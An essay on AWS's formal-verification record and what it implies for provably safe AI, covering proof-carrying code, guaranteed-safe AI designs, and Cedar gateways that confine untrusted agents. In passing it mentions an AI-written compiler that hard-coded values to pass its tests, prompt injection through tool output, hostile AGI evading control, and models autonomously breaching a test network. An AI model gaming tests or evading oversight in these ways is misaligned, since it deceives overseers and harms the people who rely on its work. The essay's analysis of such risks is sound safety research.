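# What Amazon Web Services' record of formal verification implies for software that AI models write or control

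## What AWS has proved and what a proof says

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out storage, databases and computing power, so a fault in a core component can lose data or leak secrets for many customers at once. Since 2011 its engineers have used formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking whether software does what people want. The results range from checked models of database designs to proofs about the exact bytes of single cryptographic routines.

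Some people read AWS's record of formal verification as a sign that AI systems, or the software they write and operate, could come with proofs of safety. Sceptics answer that AWS proved properties of conventional components whose behaviour people had specified. How well the record supports either view depends largely on what kind of guarantee each part of it gives.

### A proof about a refund

Take a function in an online shop that decides whether to approve a refund. It receives three whole numbers, all in cents: the amount *a* that the customer asks for, the total *r* that the shop has already refunded on the order, and the limit *L* for that order. It adds *a* to *r* and approves if the sum is no greater than *L*. The shop's rule is that refunds on an order must never exceed the limit. A formal specification is a statement in logic of what a program must or must not do, and here it could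 read: for all values of *a*, *r* and *L*,

if approve(*a*, *r*, *L*) = yes, then *a* + *r* ≤ *L*.

A tester would try some values. With a limit of 10,000 cents and 5,000 already refunded, the function correctly approves a request for 4,000 and refuses one for 6,000. But if the program stores each number in 32 bits, the largest number it can hold is 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number, as in the language Java. A request for 2,147,480,000 cents then produces a negative sum, which is below the limit, and the function approves a refund of more than 21 million dollars. Few testers would think of that request. Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Software is Infrastructure* that tests are programs too, with bugs of their own, and may miss the fault.

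Formal verification means proving by machine-checked mathematics that a program, or a model of it, meets its formal specification in every case covered. For the refund function, an engineer could use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that decides whether any values make a logical formula about numbers, strings and other data true, and gives an example if they do. The engineer asks for values at which the function returns yes although *a* + *r* is greater than *L*, and the solver finds a case like the 21-million-dollar refund. The engineer then changes the function to compare *a* with *L* − *r*, and adds the condition that *r* lies between 0 and *L*. The solver now determines that no such values exist. Testing could not have established this, because three 32-bit numbers have 2⁹⁶ combinations.

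Solvers have difficulty when the data has no fixed size, for example if the function must first add up a list of earlier refunds of any length. People or AI can handle such cases by building proofs in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Isabelle or HOL Light, in which a small core checks every step. Rao, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *S2N-BIGNUM-BENCH* that every derivation in these systems must pass through that core, however complex the tools that found it. The core therefore rejects a proof that contains a mistake, and a careless attempt at worst wastes the time spent on it.

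The guarantee from the refund proof depends on other things working correctly. The compiler must translate the function faithfully, the processor must subtract as its manual describes, and the solver must be right when it finds no counterexample. The rest of the shop's software must also pass in the true value of *r*. Everything that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold is called the trusted computing base. The specification can also be wrong. A function that refuses every refund satisfies the formula above, though no shop wants such a function. This difference between what the formal specification requires and what people wanted is called the specification gap.

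### Four kinds of guarantee

AWS uses the term "formal methods" broadly. In *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services*, Brooker and Desai (2025) use it for methods that include theorem proving, random-input testing and the monitoring of running systems. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term alone whether a proof exists or what it proves. The table sorts the work by what it guarantees.

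| Kind of work | Object | Property | Tools | What AWS still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design models | An abstract description of a distributed system | For example, the system never loses committed data | TLA+ and P, two languages for describing designs, with model checkers | The model captures what matters, and the running code follows it |
| Answers about policies | A customer's access policy | For example, the policy gives the public no access | SMT solvers | The translation into logic is right, and so is the question |
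| Proofs about code | Source code or machine code | For example, the code computes what its specification defines | Proof assistants and automatic program verifiers | The specification, the model of the language or processor, the proof tool, and callers that respect the conditions |
| Testing against a specification | Running code, or logs of it | The runs examined agree with the specification | Generated tests, simulation, fault injection, log checking | The runs that nobody examined behave in the same way |

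### Designs as models: TLA+ and P

AWS first applied formal methods to the designs of its systems. Many of its services are distributed systems, which run on large numbers of machines that exchange messages. Some of the most dangerous bugs in these systems are design errors: programmers implement the design faithfully, but the design mishandles a rare combination of failures. *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers took up TLA+, a specification language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport that builds on set theory and logic.

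An engineer writes an abstract version of the design, often a few hundred lines long, and describes its surroundings, including networks that drop messages, disks that fail, machines that crash and restart, and operators who intervene. The engineer also states the design's required properties, which include safety properties, which limit what the system may do (it never loses committed data), and liveness properties, which state what it must eventually do (every request gets a response). A program called a model checker then checks every sequence of events that the model allows for an instance of limited size. If it finds a sequence that breaks a property, it prints that sequence step by step.

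The best-known bug that formal methods caught at AWS was in DynamoDB, a database launched in January 2012. Tim Rath had designed the mechanism that keeps copies of the data in several data centres. He had tested the code against simulated network faults, run it under stress on real hardware and written informal proofs, which found some bugs. He then learned TLA+, wrote a specification in a couple of weeks and ran the model checker on a cluster of ten machines. The checker found a sequence of failures and recoveries, interleaved with other processing, that could lose data. The shortest version has 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug, and Rath is convinced that more of them would not have found it.

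Results for other AWS services were similar, if less dramatic. In S3, AWS's main storage service, an 804-line model of a network algorithm exposed two bugs. A 645-line model of how S3 redistributes data exposed another, then one more in the engineers' first proposed fix. A 102-line model exposed three bugs in EBS, the service that supplies virtual disks. Model checking is exhaustive only for the properties that somebody has written down, so the engineers missed a liveness bug in an internal lock manager, where they had checked no liveness property.

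By the time of the 2014 paper, seven teams were using TLA+, and it had been used on ten large systems. Amazon Web Services (2023) reported in a conference talk that a search of Amazon's code found more than 100 TLA+ models. Many engineers still found the language too close to mathematics, and since 2019 AWS has developed P, in which a designer describes a system as state machines that send each other messages. The S3 team used P for a risky change from eventual consistency, under which a read could return old data for a while, to having every read return the latest write. Brooker and Desai report that the team eliminated several design bugs early by modeling the change in P. For Aurora, a relational database, modeling in P and TLA+ showed that a distributed commit could take 1.5 network round trips instead of 2 with no loss of safety.

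None of this proves anything about the code that runs. Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows that the program implements the verified design. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015), the journal version of the paper, gives a blunt answer: "we do not know". It still treats verifying the design as worthwhile, which is reasonable because code that faithfully follows a broken design is broken too.

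They also describe a kind of failure that their models could not predict. A server slows down briefly, its clients time out and retry, the retries add load, and the service stays unusable although no step violates any logical property. Ten years later, Brooker and Desai write that AWS increasingly studies such failures by simulation, partly with existing TLA+ and P models, and that the tools for this are still in an early stage.

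### Policies and code

AWS customers write access policies that state who may access their data. An AWS tool named Zelkova translates a policy into a formula and uses SMT solvers to answer questions about it, such as whether it allows public access. The answer is a proof about the policy as written, but it doesn't show whether the customer intended to write that policy.

AWS has also proved properties of actual programs, mostly where a mistake would cause a security breach. It rewrote the engine that decides whether to allow each request to its services and proved that the new version meets a specification. It also verified the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps customers' virtual machines apart. Brooker and Desai describe two more examples, Cedar and Firecracker. For Cedar, a language for permissions, AWS proved security properties of one implementation and tests the production version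 against it. Firecracker runs lightweight virtual machines, and AWS proved properties of the emulated devices through which an untrusted guest system reaches its host.

### The cryptography proofs

The fullest public account concerns cryptography, because AWS publishes both the code and the proofs. Boston, Breese and colleagues explain in *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* that cryptography suits formal verification because its algorithms have clear specifications and its code depends on very little else. But every packet a cloud service sends involves some cryptography, so programmers have optimised these routines for speed until they barely resemble the definitions they implement, which makes them hard to verify.

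The team, from AWS and the verification company Galois, worked on two routines from AWS-LC, the cryptographic library that AWS uses across its services. AES-256-GCM encrypts data, and SHA-384 computes a short fingerprint of it. In one small step of SHA-384, for example, the specification rotates the bits of a 64-bit word *x* to the right by 28, 34 and 39 places, and combines the three results with XOR, a bit-by-bit operation. The optimised code rotates *x* by 5 places, XORs the result with *x*, rotates by 6, XORs with *x* again and finally rotates by 28. The two methods give the same result because successive rotations add up: 6 + 28 = 34 and 5 + 6 + 28 = 39. A verifier has to prove that they agree for every possible *x*, and do the same for all the other rearrangements in the routine.

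Their tool, SAW, runs the program on symbols instead of actual data, so each output becomes a formula in terms of the inputs. It then compares this formula with a specification in Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms. Solvers could not complete the comparison automatically, so the engineers had to guide them with rewriting rules. The proofs show that, for particular input lengths, the code gives the same outputs as the specification and makes no memory errors. The team chose those lengths to exercise every branch. The proofs do not cover timing leaks or the strength of the AES and SHA-384 algorithms themselves.

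AWS has also verified machine code. Its s2n-bignum library does arithmetic on very large integers, and programmers wrote it by hand in assembly language and proved it correct in HOL Light. *Soundness of s2n-bignum Formal Verification* (Harrison, 2026), by the AWS scientist John Harrison, who created HOL Light, divides each theorem into a precondition, a postcondition and a frame condition. The precondition is that the code is in memory and the inputs are in the right places. The postcondition is that the processor, as a formal model describes it, will eventually reach a state in which the function has returned and the output holds the correct result, for instance the product of *m* and *n* modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19. The frame condition is that only the registers and memory on a stated list may end up with different values. The theorem is about the actual bytes of the compiled file, so it doesn't rely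 on the compiler or assembler being correct, at least until another project assembles the same source afresh. Rao and colleagues divide the work into stating the correct behaviour as a mathematical proposition and proving that proposition, and human experts did both for s2n-bignum.

AWS reports large gains in speed alongside the proofs. Amazon Science's *Better-performing "25519" elliptic-curve cryptography* gives figures for x25519, with which two parties agree on a secret key, and Ed25519, which signs data. Averaged over three processor types, the new code performed 113% more x25519 operations per second than the old, 108% more Ed25519 signings and 37% more signature verifications. For RSA, an older encryption scheme, Brooker and Desai cite gains of up to 94% on one of Amazon's own processors. The speed comes from hand-tuned assembly, and the proof gives AWS the confidence to deploy code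 that a reviewer could hardly follow. The project also reruns its proofs automatically, so no change to the implementation enters the repository until it has been proved correct.

The newest proofs cover post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but should withstand attack by quantum ones. Code for ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on keys, does arithmetic modulo 3,329 and typically stores the results as signed 16-bit integers, which go no higher than 32,767. Taking the remainder after every operation would be slow, so fast code lets values grow and reduces them later. But ten values of up to 3,328 each can add up to 33,280, which is too large for a signed 16-bit integer. Typical values are much smaller than the worst case, so an overflow bug can pass the tests and appear at random in production.

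Amazon Science's *Verifying and optimizing post-quantum cryptography at Amazon* explains the remedy. Programmers give every C function a contract that states what memory it may touch and what range its numbers lie in. CBMC, an automatic checker for C, then verifies each function against its contract. When that function calls another, CBMC relies on the called function's contract without examining its code. The assembly routines are verified with HOL Light. With the new code, AWS-LC performs 2.0 to 2.4 times as many ML-KEM operations per second as it did with the reference code.

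Kostic and Chapman (2026), in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*, count 191 CBMC proofs for ML-KEM and 193 for ML-DSA, a related digital signature standard, as well as 36 and 27 HOL Light proofs, respectively. The CBMC proofs rule out memory errors and overflows but do not establish that the C code computes ML-KEM. Only the assembly routines have proofs that their results are correct. People checked by hand that the two sets of proofs fit together, and Harrison notes that no machine-checked proof runs from the C interface through the assembly to the cryptographic specification. "Formally verified ML-KEM" is a fair description, but readers can easily take it to mean more than has been proved.

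In a talk on the x25519 and Ed25519 proofs, Amazon Web Services (2024) said that the three main assumptions are that the processor model matches real processors, that the specification is correct and that HOL Light is correct. Harrison lists eleven assumptions. People wrote the processor model by hand from the manufacturers' manuals, so an automatic test runs random instructions on both the model and real hardware for half an hour each time and compares the results. The model leaves out speculative execution, which is work a processor does ahead of time on a guess, so the proofs do not address attacks that exploit it to extract secrets. HOL Light seems the least likely of the three to be wrong. Its core is about 400 lines long, with ten rules of inference and three axioms, and nobody has found an error there since 2003 that would let a false theorem through. But it depends on the compiler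 and runtime of OCaml, the language it is written in.

Like the refund function that refuses everyone, a routine that reads outside its bounds could still satisfy a theorem about correct results, because every read from memory succeeds in the processor model. AWS has since added separate proofs of memory safety, showing that the functions AWS-LC uses stay within bounds. The same proofs show that the functions' sequence of instructions and memory accesses does not depend on secret data.

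### Testing against a specification

The remaining work is testing rather than proof, although Brooker and Desai present it as part of the same portfolio. Here a formal specification serves as an oracle, which supplies the right answer for any test. The engineers who built ShardStore, a component of S3, wrote specifications of its correct behaviour, generated large numbers of inputs, simulated hardware failures and compared what the code did with what the specifications required. Other teams run a distributed system inside a simulator that controls the timing of every message, so that a test can deliberately impose an unlucky order of events. Engineers working on a version of Aurora that splits a database across machines generated random queries and compared its answers with those of the ordinary version.

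Since 2023 a tool named PObserve has made it partly possible to check whether code matches its design, an old question about TLA+. PObserve takes logs from a running system and checks whether the P specification allows the recorded behaviour. It can check only runs that have already happened.

S3 shows why the distinctions matter. Its move to strong consistency relied on a model written in P, and the ShardStore work consisted of testing. Both are serious engineering, and AWS rightly calls them formal methods, but neither is a proof about the code that stores customers' files. Someone who hears that AWS "uses formal methods on S3" might well think such a proof exists.

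### The question about AI

People wrote nearly all of the software in this record, along with its specifications and proofs, but AI has begun to help with the proofs. AWS engineers wrote the HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM themselves. For parts of ML-DSA, Kostic and Chapman report that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the proof and an engineer steered and corrected it.

An AI model could write the refund function, and the same solver could check it against the same formula. The model could also run the refund desk, where it would read complaints, decide whom to believe and call the function. The proof would still guarantee the cap on refunds for each order, but the shop has no formula for whether the model judged a complaint fairly. What does AWS's record imply for a program that an AI model writes or operates?

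## The case that AWS is a precedent for provably safe AI

Researchers in the provable-safety research programme would say that AWS's record implies a great deal for software that AI models write or control. The programme seeks proofs, or proved bounds on risk, for AI systems and their effects. Its members think that testing can find dangers but can't rule them out, which matters most when the opponent is cleverer than the testers.

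*Provably safe systems* (2023), by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, makes the boldest version of the case. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. Tegmark and Omohundro propose that people write down what such a system must never do, and run only versions that provably obey. They argue that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible".

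Tegmark and Omohundro expect the finished systems to be ordinary code rather than neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Networks would do the learning. AI would then write code that does the same job, or AI tools would extract what a trained network had learned and translate it into code. Tegmark (2023) gave a toy example in a conference talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, and an automatic tool extracted its method as a Python program. They then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the method adds all numbers correctly, including those not in the training data. Adding numbers is very far from what a large language model does, and Tegmark claimed only that the example shows the idea is not impossible.

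The proposal also covers hardware. Processors would not run code that lacks a proof of compliance, and secure chips in dangerous machines would check each action against a formal rule first. If terrorists tried to make a virus with an AI's help, the AI would withhold any design not proved safe, and neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones meant to spread the virus would start without a proof.

### Code that carries its own proof

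The central mechanism is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. Suppose the online shop has an untrusted AI model write the refund function. The shop publishes a specification that an approved refund never takes the total above the limit. The model returns a function and a proof that the function meets the specification. A checker that the shop trusts then checks whether each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. The shop installs the function if every line passes and the last line is the statement the shop asked for, and rejects it otherwise.

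Nobody at the shop has to read the function, follow the proof or judge whether the model can be trusted. If the model submits the version in which a huge request wraps round to a negative number, it cannot supply a valid proof, however capable it is, because none exists.

The scheme depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding one can take an enormous search, but a checker reads the finished proof only once. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python. They would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker. Humans would control the specifications, with AI's help.

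AWS already works in a similar way on s2n-bignum, where every code change needs a proof that HOL Light's small core accepts. But the library also gives reason to doubt that people need to trust only a few hundred lines, because its theorems depend on the hand-written processor model too. Proofs about machine code written by an AI would also depend on such a model.

### World model, specification and verifier

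The proof about the refund function doesn't need to mention customers. A proof that an AI system will not hurt anyone has to mention people and much else besides. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a design for such proofs. The group includes Tegmark and Omohundro as well as the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their design has three parts:

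- The world model is a formal description of the AI system's environment. Engineers write it by hand, or AI learns it from data. Given the state of the world and an output that the AI proposes, it returns what could happen as a result and how uncertain that is.
- The safety specification defines in logic which of those outcomes are acceptable, or how likely a bad one may be. The group would like society to settle these limits by collective deliberation.
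- The verifier takes the AI system, or a single output from it, and tries to show that it meets the specification according to the world model. It returns a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. Outputs that the verifier does not approve never reach the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a proof short enough for a person to read and check. They want at least level 8, at which the method can quantify how much it has left unexamined. AWS's randomly generated tests of the storage component ShardStore would probably rate about level 3, and its HOL Light proofs level 9.

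A guarantee of this kind is only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a system is proven to stay safe for *n* steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the system stays safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this minimum probability is only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand, but 99.9% if ε is one in a million.

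People are especially hard to model. The group suggests listing things a person might do, without saying how likely each is, and requiring the verifier to show that the system is safe whichever happens. Others hope that AI systems can learn suitable models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents, as they act, build models that can be formally analyzed, and cites earlier work in which researchers could measure how far a learned model departs from its environment.

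Two of the group's examples are close to AWS's business. In one, an AI system allocates computing power in a data centre that many customers share. The specification covers contracts, legal limits on computing power and protection against break-ins, while the world model includes the isolation of customers from one another. AWS has verified the component that provides this isolation, so its proofs would support the world model but establish nothing about the AI. In the other, an AI software engineer replaces old code with a verified version that does the same job. People at AWS did something similar when they rewrote the authorization engine.

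### A programme that moved towards cybersecurity

David Dalrymple, the first author, tried to put these ideas into practice as director of Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme, which began in 2024, aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and thereby help build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

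Both plans have changed. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the machine-learning capabilities that the programme needed. Dalrymple explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of those capabilities anyway. ARIA cancelled the competition for the £18 million and moved the money into tools for formal modelling and proof. Nora Ammann, who has since become director, writes in the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

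Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet, which power grids, water systems and air traffic control increasingly use in place of dedicated wires. Ammann's list of possible applications begins with cryptographic libraries and operating-system kernels. The programme's current work looks much more like AWS's than the original plan did, though it still hopes to reach energy grids, clinical trials and scientific models later.

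### The inference from AWS

None of these texts cites AWS as a precedent. Tegmark and Omohundro mention Dafny, which AWS used for its authorization engine, and seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose verification took what they call "gargantuan effort". Ammann also cites seL4, along with HACMS, a US military research programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a helicopter. The argument below is therefore one possible reconstruction, using AWS's record in place of seL4 and HACMS.

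1. Engineers can verify software on which large live systems depend. A verified engine decides whether to allow each request to AWS's services, and verified cryptographic routines run across them.
2. They can do this because they design the software for proof. No procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop, and similar limits apply to most questions about what programs do. But engineers don't need a method that works on every program. They can write programs that they know how to verify, and AWS did so when it rewrote its authorization engine and gave each C function in its ML-KEM code a contract.
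3. A small verified part can protect a large unverified one. The Nitro Isolation Engine is meant to keep virtual machines apart whatever customers run inside them, so AWS doesn't have to verify its customers' software.
4. Proofs have been rare mainly because they take so much expert labour, and AI is now taking over some of that labour, as it did in AWS's proofs for ML-DSA.
5. People will therefore be able to prove properties of far more software, including code that AI writes and the components through which AI systems act.

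This is a good argument, and AWS strengthens it in a way that seL4 and HACMS, which were research projects, do not. AWS is a business that has kept paying for proofs, gained speed from them and kept them valid as its code changed. Ammann wants verified software to survive "real-world change, integration, and adversarial pressure", and AWS's record is evidence on at least the first two. The point about design needs a small qualification, because the engineers who verified AES-256-GCM and SHA-384 worked on code that other programmers had optimised for speed. But this only suggests that verification works on somewhat more software than the argument requires.

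The conclusion is about software, but Tegmark and Omohundro want AGI that provably never lies and never invents a bioweapon. To reach that, the argument must also assume that people can define such harms in logic and model the world well enough to prove that they will not happen. AWS's record offers almost no support for this assumption, because its proofs rely on models of processors, programming languages and access policies, all of which people designed and documented. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that specifications get harder to write as AI systems work in more open-ended settings. They give the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, which is hard to specify because whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

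### Omohundro's narrower aim

Omohundro has defended the programme with an argument that relies less on this premise. One of the critic Andrew Dickson's objections was that physics, chemistry and biology lack the complete symbolic rules that such proofs would need. Omohundro replied that physicists have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday events, and that engineers already use precise models built on it. He accepted that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence that they are hard to apply. But he expected that within a decade attackers would be much more powerful and AI would be far better at mathematics. He cited experts who thought that AI would match a human PhD in theorem proving by 2026, a forecast that now looks cautious.

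Another reader asked Omohundro whether he hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely. Omohundro replied that he was focused on protecting infrastructure from attacks by AI. He said software should have no security holes, cryptography should resist mathematical attack, hardware should not leak signals, and social institutions should resist manipulation. Designers would describe a class of attackers and prove that none of them can break a stated rule, for instance by extracting a cryptographic key.

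This is close to what AWS does, except for the part about social institutions. AWS's proofs about instruction sequences and memory accesses, for example, protect keys against one class of attacker but not against attackers who exploit speculative execution.

The narrower aim requires less proof but provides less safety. A reader objected that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure in secret, and Omohundro agreed that this problem could be huge. His long-term designs require every AI system to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he thought the period before that infrastructure exists would be the most dangerous. AWS can impose its rules on every program in its own data centres, but nobody can do that for the whole world.

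### The argument from necessity

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if it can never reach a forbidden state, a complete list of the states it can reach would prove that. If no proof exists, some sequence of events must lead to a forbidden state. A sufficiently powerful AGI may find that sequence and, if it is malicious, will use it. They conclude that people need systems for which a safety proof exists, and they think this need would justify spending very large sums.

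The logic holds for a formal model of a computer, but "no proof exists" is different from "nobody has found a proof". A system can be secure even if nobody has proved it, and it may have far too many states for any machine to list. Tegmark and Omohundro concede that infrastructure could be safe without explicit proofs, but they reply that people would then be relying on beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. That is a fair reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that people can get them. Even some of those who most fear superintelligence reject the demand for provable safety. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, answers "No", because a proof about the real world can fail if people are wrong about how the world works.

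The testable part of the argument is the claim that powerful AI will find the flaws in systems without proofs. The best recent evidence is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defences than the institute's earlier ones, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

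This supports Omohundro's forecast about attackers. As recently as April, the institute had reported that a model could, for the first time, break into a small, weakly defended network. In Zero Energy the models found routes that the designers had not planned, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted. But the conditions favoured the attackers, because nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models a head start, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were switched off. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard" and none of those rated "Elite".

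The institute measured attackers, so its result can't show whether verified software would have kept them out. An attacker who steals a valid password, for example, doesn't need a flaw in the code that checks passwords. After the test, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to expose less to the internet and to install security fixes within hours, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports. The advice did not centre on proofs, which can take experts a long time for even one component, whereas most organisations can start on both of these measures now. But it still fits well with verification, because an organisation that exposes less has fewer components facing attackers, and those are the ones most worth proving correct.

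## AWS's own argument for proving the limits on an untrusted model

AWS's scientists treat the model as untrusted and prove properties of the software around it or of the work it produces. They do not propose to prove anything about the model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training and that determine its behaviour. This is a more modest aim than that of provable-safety researchers such as Tegmark, who hopes that AI will one day export what a network has learned into provably safe code that can be run instead. AWS expects to keep running the network.

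Byron Cook, who founded AWS's Automated Reasoning Group, has argued most often for proving the limits on an untrusted model. In All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning*, an interview from February 2026, he contrasts AI that writes poetry, which nobody needs to trust, with AI agents that work for a bank. He says the bank should specify "envelopes" within which its agents may act, restrict them to those envelopes, and then reason about what the agents could do together. Cook also claims that AWS's existing proofs let it accept code changes from AI and that software can check a chatbot's answers against formal rules, though neither claim has much to do with envelopes. AWS's record supports some of these claims much better than others.

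### Limits on an agent's actions

In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* (AWS, May 2026), the AWS scientists Liana Hadarean and Jean-Baptiste Tristan explain the reasoning behind the envelopes. Nobody can guarantee in advance what a large language model will decide. It may choose a harmful action with complete confidence. It also can't reliably tell its user's instructions from ones an attacker has planted in a tool's output, because both reach it as text. They conclude that the model is an "untrusted actor" for security purposes. But a model only produces output, and other software has to act on that output before any money moves. A check at that point can refuse the action, whatever led the model to request it.

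Their example, much like the refund desk, is an online retailer's customer-service agent that might pay too large a refund, discount goods the shop had excluded, or look up one customer's data while serving another. AWS's gateway checks each tool call that passes through it against rules written in Cedar and blocks any that the rules do not permit.

Hadarean and Tristan considered other places to put the limits. Prompt instructions and alignment training both rely on the model to enforce its own constraints, and an attacker may get round them. A fixed sequence of steps removes most of the reason for using an agent. People who must approve every action get tired and stop looking closely. Checks inside each tool are more robust, but auditors then have to search many programs for the rules. A sound check inside the refund tool would also stop an oversized refund, so the case for a single checkpoint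 is partly one of convenience. The checkpoint also has the advantage that its rules are in a simple language that solvers can analyse.

Hadarean and Tristan cite two precedents from AWS: IAM Access Analyzer, a service that uses solvers to show customers who can reach their data, and proofs about network configurations. These fit closely because "This agent may refund up to $500" has much the same form as "this account may read that file", and the solver's work is the same whether the requester is a person or a neural network. AWS can also cite its proofs about one implementation of Cedar.

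Cook offers a different precedent for systems of several agents. In *The Great Security Update*, a December 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says that reasoning about such systems looks a lot like reasoning about microservices, the small programs that together make up a service such as S3. This comparison is weaker because engineers can describe what a microservice should do at each step, but nobody has a comparable description of an AI agent. Engineers could instead assume that an agent may do anything its envelope allows. That might be enough to prove one of Cook's examples, that a bank's agents never pass information between its consumer and investment arms. Cook also wants assurance that agents will eventually complete their tasks, but this assumption could not prove, for example, that they will finish a customer's transfer, because an agent that does nothing also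 stays within its envelope.

### Changes written by coding agents

Cook says that when a coding agent changes a component AWS has already verified, such as its authorization engine, AWS can apply its existing proof tools. He reports that teams with this "scaffolding" can deploy AI-written code and don't often have to withdraw it, though he gives no figures.

Here the precedent and the new use are almost the same. People wrote the specifications before any AI touched the code, and the proof tools check a change the same way whoever wrote it. If a coding agent speeds up a multiplication routine in s2n-bignum, its code has to satisfy the same theorem as an engineer's would. This claim is therefore the best supported of those AWS makes, but it covers only the components AWS has already specified and the properties in those specifications.

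Elsewhere AWS accepts weaker guarantees. One analysis, run across Amazon, traces where each service's data goes to ensure, for example, that no service ever logs credentials. To look for rare bugs in large systems, AWS has a tool that combines language models with automated reasoning. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) reports that the tool found more than 800 bugs in 22 open-source projects, and AWS also uses it on Aurora, DynamoDB and EBS.

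Leonardo de Moura, the AWS scientist who created the proof assistant Lean, wants proof to cover far more of the world's software. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he trusts only Lean's small proof-checking core, cross-checked by independent versions of it, and not the AI, the automation or even the human guidance. He told Ben Lorica in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026) that Lean users can export their proofs to other checkers, two of which are themselves verified. Tegmark advocates much the same division of labour, which he calls "vericoding", so the two camps largely agree on AI-written code.

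De Moura also writes that "a proof cannot be gamed". His example is an AI-written C compiler that contained hard-coded values to pass its tests, which would not work for proving a theorem about every input. He is right about hard-coding, but someone still has to choose a theorem worth proving. As a shortcut, De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and having the AI prove that its fast version does the same thing. Cook says proofs that two programs are equivalent are among the easiest in the field. They suit rewrites of old code well, though a faithful rewrite also keeps the old program's mistakes.

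### Answers checked against written rules

AWS's *Prove it part 1*, a page for start-ups, gives the example of a lending chatbot that tells a customer 8% down is enough for a mortgage when the lender requires 20%. AWS sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks to catch such errors. AWS says customers can also use it with models from OpenAI and Google, so it does not depend on knowing anything about a model's weights.

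Cook explained in the podcast how the service works. A language model first translates the customer's written policy into logic. The service then picks out corner cases and shows the customer what answers the formula would give. The customer, who doesn't need to know any logic, objects in plain language to any wrong answer, and the language model revises the formula. Once the chatbot is in use, a language model translates each user's question into logic several times, and a theorem prover tests whether the translations are equivalent. If they are, the service uses the rules to prove or disprove the chatbot's answer. If one translation mentions a first-class seat and another a coach seat, the service can ask the user which is right.

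Agreement between translations makes an error less likely, but they could all contain the same error. "That's why we're 99%, not 100%," Cook said.

Cook compares this service to AWS's work on access policies, and says that a policy based on the Family and Medical Leave Act, a US law on time off work, is very similar to a policy for S3. That may be true once both are formulas, but AWS customers write S3 policies in a formal language, whereas Congress wrote the Act in English. The earlier work therefore supports the part of the service that reasons about formulas, but is little evidence for the part that translates English into them. A better precedent for the translation is the way experts have traditionally written specifications, which Cook also describes. A specialist in formal methods and, say, a railway engineer go through examples together until neither can find another problem. The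 new service replaces that specialist with a language model.

AWS's own descriptions show the same division. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises both "mathematically rigorous guarantees" and "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses. Both claims can be true only if the guarantee begins after the translation. AWS's more careful *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) says that the quality of the results depends on how well the customer has defined the policy.

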